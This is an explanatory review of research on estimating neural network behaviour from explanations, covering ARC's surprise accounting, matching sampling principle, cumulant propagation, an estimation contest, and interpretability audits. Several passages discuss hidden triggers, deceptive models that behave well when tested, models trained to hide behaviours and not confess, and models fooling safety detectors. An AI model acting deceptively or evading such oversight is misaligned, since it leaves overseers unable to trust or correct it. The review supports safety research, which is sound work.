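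The rules for making estimates can also supply information that the score doesn't count. If the rules included a one-bit instruction meaning "run the circuit on every input", an explanation consisting of that instruction would have a total surprise of 1 bit. That is far better than the 23-bit explanation, but nobody would learn anything from it. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same estimation rules, fixed before anyone saw the network.

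So the counts differ, and ARC has not settled on one. The 2026 update says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe structure and use it to improve an estimate. Its author, an ARC researcher writing in a personal capacity, calls continued failure to find good toy examples "a huge red flag".

### True arguments that mislead

An estimate depends on which structure people report, and it can get worse even when every report is true. The running example in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), a sum of digits, also shows how selective reporting works.

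One example is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the 20 digits, the expected value of each is 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The true sum is 78. If someone proves that the digit from √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Once they prove all 20 digits, the estimate is exactly 78.

Now suppose the person supplying the proofs wants a high estimate and reports only digits of 5 or more. These nine digits add up to 60, so the estimate becomes 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. Someone who wanted a low estimate could report only the other eleven, which add up to 18, and get 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5. All the proofs are correct in both cases, but both estimates are further from the truth than the original guess of 90.

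A developer who wants to release a model has a similar incentive to look for structure that lowers the estimated risk and to stop looking once the estimate is low enough. Adding bits to the score for each argument limits how much the developer can report, but the developer can still choose which arguments to include.

Christiano and colleagues accept that no estimator can avoid this completely. Even an unbiased search will sometimes find a valid argument that makes the estimate worse, and someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them. They therefore propose judging an estimator by its robustness. When the original argument is sound, the estimate should stay close to its original value whatever further arguments an adversary adds.

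In the digits example, an opponent could undo the damage by reporting the missing digits. This suggests letting a second team, with the opposite incentive, add to any explanation used in a safety decision. It would help most when the two teams can find all the relevant structure. Christiano and colleagues describe cases in harder problems where cherry-picked arguments keep the estimates from settling on a reasonable value in any finite time.

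### Consistency conditions for estimators

If estimates can be pushed around, it would at least help to have agreed rules for how an argument should change them. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* proposes six:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same amount.
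- If someone proves that a quantity is not negative, its estimate is not negative either.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments does not change it.
- If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that meets all of these requirements, even though the requirements sound undemanding. They had little earlier work to build on. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that heuristic arguments are common in several fields but that few people have tried to formalise the rules that govern them.

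Their own candidate works through a computation step by step, keeping track of selected correlations and treating the rest as zero. It fails the condition about proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, as do Y and Z, and nobody has worked out the correlation between X and Z. If we treat it as zero, the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

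1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2.

A square can't be negative, so this is impossible. A more sensible guess for the missing correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, since X and Z both follow Y closely, which makes the estimate 0.42. For more complicated relationships among many variables, Christiano and colleagues did not know how to make the sensible guess without enormous computation. "Assume no structure" therefore needs interpretation, because known structure can make further structure likely.

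The 2024 paper adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In the digits example, the estimate before anyone looks at √101 is 90. The best guess about what the estimate will be after someone proves that digit should also be 90. If it were 95, we should already have raised the estimate to 95. Christiano and colleagues call this iterated estimation and write it as

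G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Here G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a subset of Π. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires the error in one estimate to be uncorrelated with the estimator's other estimates, where the correlation is itself computed using the estimator. Otherwise, adding a multiple of one of those other estimates would improve the first.

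Both conditions are hard to use as tests. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by special-casing questions about its own output and returning whatever number the rule requires. The paper therefore also considers whether errors average out over a known collection of problems, which anyone can check from outside. Even this is hard to achieve. For the fairly simple task of estimating the average product of several correlated normal variables, the paper proves that computing a basic kind of accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. Approximate versions are feasible under some assumptions.

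These conditions would rule out many bad estimators, but they do not solve the problem of selective reporting, because they apply only to arguments chosen without regard to their effect on the estimate. If a developer reports only large digits, anyone who knows this can predict that the estimate will be too high, no matter how consistent the estimator is.

### What the score implies about unseen inputs

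An explanation of typical behaviour can extend to untested inputs. Suppose researchers had tested the Boolean circuit on only 100 of its 256 inputs and then found the full pattern. The pattern would show that the circuit also outputs TRUE on the other 156, because the explanation describes the circuit's structure and not only the outputs they observed.

But an explanation can get a low score while leaving out a rare mechanism. Omitting the trigger that occurs on one input in 100,000 adds 10 to the loss on each triggered input, which is 10/ln 2, or about 14.4, bits of extra surprise. If describing the trigger takes 50 bits, including it lowers the total only when the data contain at least four triggered inputs, which requires about 400,000 inputs on average. With 10,000 inputs, the explanation with the lowest total will almost always leave the trigger out.

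In this respect surprise accounting behaves like other average-case scores, although it penalises the omission properly if the data contain enough examples. Researchers could instead score explanations of the rare behaviour, provided they can define it precisely and specify the inputs. The choice of inputs matters because a shift in the distribution can make poor worst-case performance much more likely to show up, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* points out.

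ARC proposes building the explanation while the network is training to deal with hidden triggers. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone had scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them afterwards would reveal no more than running the network. Watching the training could reveal structure as it forms, but it would require access to the whole training run, which outside evaluators rarely have.

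ARC has also drawn attention to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about obstacles to its plans. One obstacle is that some behaviour can't be explained by the network alone. A language model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" because it learned that fact from text. Researchers have to accept such facts as given, or the explanation would have to include the history of Australia. But if they could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a given fact about the data, the explanation would be useless for safety. Someone has to decide which facts an explanation may assume. An automated search for explanations would also need to focus on the parts of the network that matter.

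ARC's 2026 update says that public accounts from before its recent progress, including Matolcsi's, miss much of what is now central to its work. The update distinguishes the model from the world. Training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people and perhaps to fool them, so researchers should not assume that the model's untested behaviour resembles its tested behaviour. Nothing has optimised the world in that way, so researchers can learn facts about the data from samples. This distinction seems sensible for facts such as the name of a capital city, but it is less reassuring when an attacker chooses the inputs, because those inputs are optimised too.

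## Estimates judged against random sampling

Counting an explanation's bits requires someone to decide how surprising each step is. In 2025, ARC adopted a goal that needs less judgment. A program uses the explanation to estimate a number, such as how often a network gives a certain output, and researchers compare the estimate's error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. Sampling is a demanding baseline because it works on any network and requires no understanding of it.

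### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC most wants to estimate how often a second program, the detector, would label a model's output catastrophic. Developers could search for kinds of input that make catastrophes more likely and train the model to behave well on them. Each round requires an estimate of the current probability of a catastrophe, and sampling can't provide a useful one when catastrophes are very rare.

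In ARC's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million, and the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Someone who knows the structure can measure the conditions separately, with about a million runs for each.

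Three million runs would produce only about three cases of each condition, even if researchers checked every condition on every run, so the estimates would be rough. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take around 100 cases of each condition, or 100 million runs, which is still only one ten-billionth of 10¹⁸.

The reduction in sampling depends entirely on the claim that the three conditions are independent. Suppose a trigger that occurs on one input in 100 million makes all three conditions true at once. Each condition still holds on about one input in a million, but the probability of a catastrophe is now at least 10⁻⁸. At a billion queries a day, that means at least ten catastrophes a day, while the estimate implies one every 2.7 million years. Three million random runs have only a 3% chance of including the trigger.

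### The matching sampling principle

If we average a network's output over N random inputs, the expected squared error of the result is the variance of the output divided by N. A behaviour that occurs on 10% of inputs has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With 10,000 random inputs, the expected squared error is 0.000009, so the measured frequency is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points.

ARC conjectures that an estimate based on an explanation can always do this well, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. In its first version, every type of network has an estimation procedure G, and every setting θ of the network's weights has a short explanation π, such that

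(G(θ, π, N) − average output)² ≤ variance of the output / N

for every N, with G taking no more than about the time of N runs. In words, the estimate's squared error is no larger than the error we would expect from sampling with the same compute. "Short" means that the explanation's length is at most proportional to the number of weights. ARC expects these explanations to be in a formal language that a program can use, and they may be as hard for a person to follow as the network itself.

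G must also be mechanistic, or it could simply sample. ARC has no formal definition of this, but it gives an example. Suppose the explanation gives reason to expect an average output of 0, and G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and keep 0 as its estimate for the rest, because nothing in the explanation connects the tested inputs to the others.

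Despite this apparent handicap, ARC argues that such an estimator should do as well as random sampling. By the reasoning of its No-Coincidence Principle, an explanation can include whatever structure causes a large gap between a simple estimate and the truth. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a simple argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that several gates share inputs, as in the earlier circuit of AND gates. Another is that only the first ten bits matter and, by chance, 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. In that case, the explanation only needs to identify the bits that matter, and G can try the combinations.

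If G can run only 512 of the 1,024 combinations in the time allowed, it can assume that half of the others give 1. For a circuit whose outputs are otherwise random, its expected squared error is then about a quarter of the error from sampling. Because this improvement is modest, ARC aims only to match sampling in general. It hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to use.

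For rare events, however, the inequality is too easy to satisfy at small budgets. Suppose an event has probability p and the explanation estimates it as zero. The squared error is p², while the expected squared error from sampling N runs is p(1 − p)/N. The zero estimate therefore does at least as well as sampling whenever N is at most (1 − p)/p, or about 1/p. For a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 inputs, this holds at every budget up to about 100,000 runs. The full principle rules out the zero estimate because it covers all budgets, but a test at a single budget may not. To test an estimate of a rare event, researchers need either a budget well above 1/p or a score based on the error relative to p.

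### Random questions instead of one

The first version also has a worse flaw. The explanation could just be the correct average to 20 decimal places, and G could print it. The error would be almost zero, although nobody had explained anything.

ARC's repair is to ask many questions about the same network. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x, and G has to estimate the average output over x for a context it receives only after the explanation is fixed. The requirement becomes

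average over c of (G(θ, π, c, N) − average over x of M(c, x))² ≤ (1/N) × average over c of the variance over x of M(c, x),

where M(c, x) is the network's output. If a context is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, far too many for a short explanation to list the answers. With a ten-bit context there would be only 1,024, and a list might fit. The repair therefore works only if the number of questions is much larger than the explanation could cover one by one.

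The revised principle still applies to every setting of the weights, including one chosen to make estimation difficult, but it averages the error over contexts. ARC does not ask for accuracy on every context because a context could encode a program, and G would then have to predict the behaviour of any program from an explanation written before the program was chosen.

This is reasonable for a general theory, but the average can hide a large error on a rare question, just as average loss can hide rare triggers. Suppose G is exactly right about nearly every question but off by 1 on one question in 100,000. Its mean squared error is 0.00001, the same as sampling with 9,000 runs if the average variance is 0.09. But 9,000 random runs on the question G gets wrong would almost certainly give an answer close to the truth. A safety team does not pick its questions at random, so it might ask that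 one.

### Explanations that nobody has to verify

A good explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, based on its proposal to build the explanation during training. The program that builds it may take about as long as the training, so at worst it would roughly double the total running time. In this version, the error is an average over training runs as well as contexts, so the method could occasionally produce a bad explanation of a particular network.

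Neither version requires G to check that the explanation is true. ARC defends this with the case of a training process that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining program can detect that this happened but may have no short proof of it. It can then only output the claim that the network is a lucky one, and G has to use that claim without proof. ARC considers a version with verification but expects it to be impractical, because G's allowed running time would have to grow by a factor of the size of the network's parameters.

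The accuracy guarantee therefore applies to the whole process of training and explaining, not to an explanation from another source. An outside evaluator who receives only the finished network and its explanation would have to trust that the developer ran the explaining program honestly. The proofs about Max-of-K networks have an advantage here because their bounds hold even if the explanation is false, though a false explanation could make the bounds useless.

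### AlgZoo: 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each.

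| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of a hand-built network | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | 100% | Full, about 40 bits |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Probably full; roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | No adequate estimate |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network compares two output scores, and the difference between them has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. The positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six input regions. In four of the regions, the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost the same. Based on the geometry of these regions, the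 error rate is about one input in 2π × 2,048, or 13,000.

This estimate is very close to the measured error rate and takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. Under surprise accounting, the checks account for about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, in which case no simpler explanation has been missed.

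The same approach would fail on a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Even for the 32-parameter network, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. It produced two estimates that use different amounts of compute and are roughly as efficient as sampling, and it believes it has "more-or-less" a full understanding of the network.

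For the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. Some track the largest number so far, and others do the same but leave out one position. This is a sensible way to do the task, because if leaving out a position lowers the maximum, that position holds the largest number and the new maximum is the second-largest. The researchers extended the idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

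The hand-built network does not prove that the researchers understand the trained one. It has 22 hidden neurons, more than the original, and they could not match most of the original's neurons to it. They also did not know how the small errors in their approximations add up. As an estimate of the trained network's accuracy, 99% is 3.7 percentage points too high, a squared error of about 0.0014. Estimating the accuracy from N random inputs has an expected squared error of 0.953 × 0.047/N, which is equally large when N is about 33. So the estimate from the hand-built network is no better than one from running the trained network on 33 random inputs.

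That score is harsh because an explanation gets little credit for identifying real parts of the mechanism. But it keeps us from accepting a plausible algorithm as an explanation of the specific network we are studying.

An estimate for one network can also be right by luck. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially, and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Guessing 100% accuracy, which worked on the Max-of-K networks, would fail this test. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on the 432-parameter network.

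### Cumulant propagation in wide random networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) set the weights of MLPs at random and estimated each network's average output over normally distributed inputs. (Here an MLP is a whole network of fully connected layers, not a part of a transformer.) The method uses each network's weights, so each estimate is specific to one network.

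The method, cumulant propagation, replaces individual inputs with summary statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, such as lopsidedness.

1. Start with the inputs, which have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. Work out how the first layer's weights change the cumulants. This step follows simple rules and adds no error of its own.
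3. Approximate the effect of ReLU on them, keeping cumulants only up to a chosen order K.
4. Repeat for each layer and read off the means of the outputs.

The third step is easy for a single neuron. If its input is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its output after ReLU has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without running any examples. The errors come from later layers, where the inputs are no longer exactly normal and neurons are slightly correlated. Both problems are small in a wide random network because each neuron adds up many small contributions. Wu and colleagues found that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons per layer.

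Even with random weights, the method's accuracy depends on which terms it ignores. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as a network gets wider, but the variance of a single neuron does not. When the researchers removed two adjustments that account for such differences, the error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

For a network of width n with a fixed number of layers, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². It also ignores constant factors, which can be large, so the experiments are a better guide to the practical gain.

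The tests used ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, and about 17 billion random inputs per network to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than random sampling's for the same compute. With four, it was generally 10 to 100 times lower, and in some cases more than 100 times lower. With eight, the versions that tracked cumulants up to fourth order did worse than sampling. The method's error grows roughly as the number of layers to the power K, where K is the highest cumulant order tracked. At third order, doubling the depth therefore makes the error about eight times as large, while sampling error does not grow with depth.

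Cumulant propagation was especially good at estimating how often rare events occur. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's value exceeded 3 and estimated how often it did. They compared the results with sampling that used a similar amount of computation, about 5,695 runs. If none of those runs produced a case, the 3/N rule would rule out only frequencies above about 0.05%. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000. It remained better than the alternatives, including always guessing zero, until the frequency was close to one in 57 million.

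This is strong evidence that an estimate can describe events too rare to sample. But these events are in the tails of fairly regular distributions in random networks. A hidden trigger in a trained network would be the kind of unusual structure that the method assumes is absent.

In an early test that supports the same conclusion, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the small network's weights became less random as it learned. They propose treating trained weights as a combination of a structured part and a random part, but have not yet done so. The method is also hard to apply to language models because it needs a formula for the input distribution, and none exists for real text.

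### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2025) compares two other kinds of method for estimating rare events in small language models. Each method estimates how often a transformer's top choice would be a particular unlikely token when its inputs come from an exactly specified distribution.

Importance sampling looks for inputs that produce the token, draws samples from a distribution in which such inputs are common, and corrects for the change in distribution. Suppose the token is the top choice on half of the new samples, and each of those inputs is 500,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original. The estimate is 0.5/500,000, or one in a million. If the search misses a quite different kind of input that also produces the token, the estimate will usually be too low.

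Activation extrapolation instead runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its internal values or output scores, and extends the fit to the rare outcome. For example, if the token's score trails the leading score by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, a normal distribution puts its probability of coming first at about 3 in 10 million. The method requires no example of the rare output, but it fails if extreme values are more common than the fitted distribution implies.

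Importance sampling and extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling relied on finding examples of the behaviour, which a hidden trigger might prevent. Extrapolation doesn't need those examples, but it would also miss a trigger that had no effect on the model's ordinary scores.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on the results for random networks. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, each entry is a program that receives a network's weights and returns an estimate of every neuron's average output.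 Only the estimates for the last layer count towards the ranking.

The score multiplies the mean squared error by the share of the compute budget used, and lower is better. Doubling the number of random samples halves the expected error and doubles the compute, so a plain sampler gets about the same score whatever it spends. In Phase 1 the share counted as at least 10%, which meant that an entry gained nothing by spending less than that:

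score = mean squared error × max(0.1, compute used / budget).

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) specified networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, a difficult shape for cumulant propagation. The organisers reported in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

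The strongest published variations replace random inputs with a chosen set, a technique called cubature. One example is the entry described in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026; the name is a username). These networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output, and the average output is a known factor for input length times an average over directions. The entry uses 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites, or 66,048 inputs in total. They are spread so evenly that they give the exact average of any polynomial up to degree five.

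The choice of directions does not depend on the weights. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, calls the points "network-independent". The entry by skibidi toilet uses some knowledge of the network, applying exact formulas in the first two layers and saving compute by dropping neurons that are almost never active. But it mostly runs the network on the chosen inputs, so its main advantage is better numerical integration.

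*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes one of the methods that did not use sampling, a modified version of cumulant propagation with some coefficients fitted to example networks. The table gives scores on the public test networks.

| Phase 1 entry | Main method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| skibidi toilet | Cubature | 0.86 × 10⁻⁷ |
| skye_nygaard | Cubature | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Organisers' reference | Random sampling | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
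| Team Puffi | Modified cumulant propagation | 16.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

On 100 new networks, skibidi toilet measured a slightly worse score of 1.07 × 10⁻⁷. The prizes depended on a further run on unseen networks, not on the public scores.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a survey that a participant wrote with help from a language model. It reports that after a rescoring in August removed two entries with anomalously low errors, the best remaining public score was 0.18 × 10⁻⁷, about a fifth of the best published scores. The entrant had not published the method, so nobody else could tell whether it used structure in the weights.

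The poor results for cumulant methods partly reflect the scoring rule. In jamesrahenry's test, a basic analytic method and plain sampling were about equally accurate for the same compute on networks of the contest's shape, and the analytic method did better on wider or shallower ones. But the basic method uses little compute and does not improve with more time. According to skibidi toilet, the organisers' cumulant method had an error of 680 × 10⁻⁷ in its low-compute form. Even with the largest discount for low compute, that gives a score of 68 × 10⁻⁷, about ten times worse than sampling. A more accurate form reduced the error to 72 × 10⁻⁷ but needed three times the compute budget.

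Better mechanistic methods could change the ranking. The survey describes an experiment in which another participant gave an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer. The estimator would have scored about 0.55 × 10⁻⁷, better than the published cubature entries but well behind the leading entry. Nobody yet has a way to compute those means and covariances accurately enough without using too much compute.

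For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averaged a covariance-based estimate with a sampled one, weighting them 75% and 25%. Such a mixture helps because the two methods make different mistakes. If their errors are unrelated and the sampled estimate has three times the squared error of the other, the mixture has 25% less squared error than the covariance-based estimate alone. The entry reported a 24.85% improvement over its baseline.

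### What a low error certifies

In the contest, a low score shows that a method computes an average efficiently. The method need not explain the network, as the success of cubature shows. The organisers evidently saw this possibility, since they offered a separate prize for ideas. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC awards this prize at its own discretion and is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code. This leaves human judges to apply the requirement that an estimate be mechanistic.

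The score also depends on how accurately the organisers measure compute. The survey reports that one participant found and disclosed a bug that left some additions uncounted, which roughly doubled the number of samples an entry could use within the compute limit. In Phase 2, all computation had to go through the official counter.

Even without sampling, an estimate can be accurate when the steps behind it are wrong. In another experiment that jamesrahenry describes, a participant replaced a tuned estimator's variances with the correct ones, and the final answer became 8.5 times worse. The estimator had been accurate because its internal errors cancelled, and correcting one of them left the others uncancelled.

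The most serious limitation for safety is that researchers can check an estimate only if they know the true answer. Wu and colleagues needed 17 billion runs to get theirs, which is enough to measure events as rare as one in 57 million but far too few to measure a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. For events too rare to sample, they would have to trust that a method accurate on more common events stays accurate on much rarer ones, and a hidden trigger is a good reason to doubt that it does.

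Researchers could test a method on networks with planted mechanisms. They could build some networks in which several rare conditions are independent by design, and others in which a hidden trigger links them, so that they know both probabilities without sampling. They could then check whether the method tells the two kinds of network apart. Even a method that passed would estimate only how often the detector reports a catastrophe, and ARC accepts that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it.

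## Tests of whether an explanation helps with a safety task

A few months after the causal scrubbing experiments, one of the researchers involved wrote that they no longer knew what the percentage scores meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically right, but the actual scores were much lower, and it was unclear whether such incomplete explanations were good enough for alignment work or close to useless. The researcher proposed using the score to search for explanations but judging them by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail or telling which of several mechanisms it is using. Developers already treat language models this way, training them to predict text but judging them largely by the quality of what they write.

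### Hubinger's case for testing understanding

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger argued that safety evaluations should test how well developers understand their model, not only how it behaves. Behavioural tests work fairly well for capabilities, because a model has trouble hiding an ability once someone trains it on the task. They work less well for alignment, because a deceptive model can behave well whenever it might be under test. Hubinger wanted developers to show that they know what sort of model they have and why training produced it, with stricter requirements for more capable models.

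Nobody knows how to measure this. Hubinger considered three existing tests and found problems with all of them:

- Causal scrubbing can show that an explanation is sufficient but not that it is necessary, which is why the claim that the whole model matters passes.
- In an auditing game, one team looks for a flaw that another team has planted in a model. This tests the auditors' tools across many models, not anyone's understanding of a particular one.
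- Prediction tests can reward people who understand nothing. Someone could predict a model's behaviour by training a similar model and watching what it does. Success may also fail to carry over to the cases that matter most, such as a model that misbehaves only after a signal no evaluator can produce.

Hubinger later suggested a weaker standard that would require companies to explain each failure after it happened. Explaining every past failure exactly would be hard, but the explanation would come too late if nobody could recover from the failure.

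The objections are good reasons not to treat success at a task as proof of understanding. But a task can still show that an explanation does not help, as much of the recent evidence does.

### Predicting a model's answers

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built *ALMANACS*, an early automated benchmark for simulatability. They asked two small language models yes-or-no questions on 12 safety-related topics, such as power seeking and sycophancy. GPT-4 then predicted each model's probability of answering "yes" to new questions after seeing ten similar questions with the model's answers and, in some conditions, explanations of those answers.

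None of the four explanation methods consistently helped GPT-4 predict the models' answers. Without explanations, the average KL divergence between predicted and actual answers was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it was 0.09–0.10 for the first model and 0.08–0.10 for the second. GPT-4 predicted better when the researchers gave it explanations they knew to be correct, so the problem probably wasn't an inability to use explanations.

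Explanations that models write about themselves have done better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether each of two patients has heart disease. Five other models predicted the answer to the second question, with and without the tested model's explanation of its first answer. The score is

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

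If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The formula resembles loss recovered, but its baseline is a capable predictor without an explanation, which is much harder to beat than a model with shuffled answers. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

However, 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

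A self-explanation also comes from the model whose honesty is in question. A deceptive model could give accurate explanations for its ordinary answers and false ones for the rare answers that matter, and its average gain would hardly change.

Automated predictors may also not need the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, using test sets in which the classifier was wrong half the time. A predictor that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct label would score 50%. Given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

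Researchers can hide the category names to prevent this, but then an explanation can score well by revealing them. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only named the predicted category, and it beat every other concept-based method. A simulatability score therefore needs two controls, one with no explanation and one with an explanation that only reveals the category names.

### Activation tools and 1,294 prompt edits

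*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that describe a model's activations. The researchers searched mostly real conversations for surprising behaviours, rather than planting them, and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

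They turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In other runs, it could also use one of the tools:

- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations;
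- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words;
- a sparse autoencoder with a written description of each feature.

The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same result. Claude Fable 5 also tried to improve the prompts and settings for each tool in an overnight run, but this did not help.

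The tools usually detected both the concept that an edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit mattered.

The result is a serious problem for anyone who treats a description of activations as a causal explanation. It is weaker evidence about circuits, because none of the tools traced how one part of the model affects another. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let predictors intervene on the model, since that would come close to running the experiment whose outcome they were supposed to predict. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how much a perfect explanation would have helped.

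### Looking for planted flaws

The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games. The largest comparison is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring one country's interests, and not to reveal it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

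| What the investigator could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat plus many samples of the model writing the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat plus many answers that begin with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat plus "honesty" steering of the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that do use internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points for models with stronger training against confessing.

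In one case, a sparse autoencoder helped the investigator find a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. But two of the black-box tools each led to success in 15 of 16, so comparing the autoencoder only with chat would have made it look much more valuable than it was.

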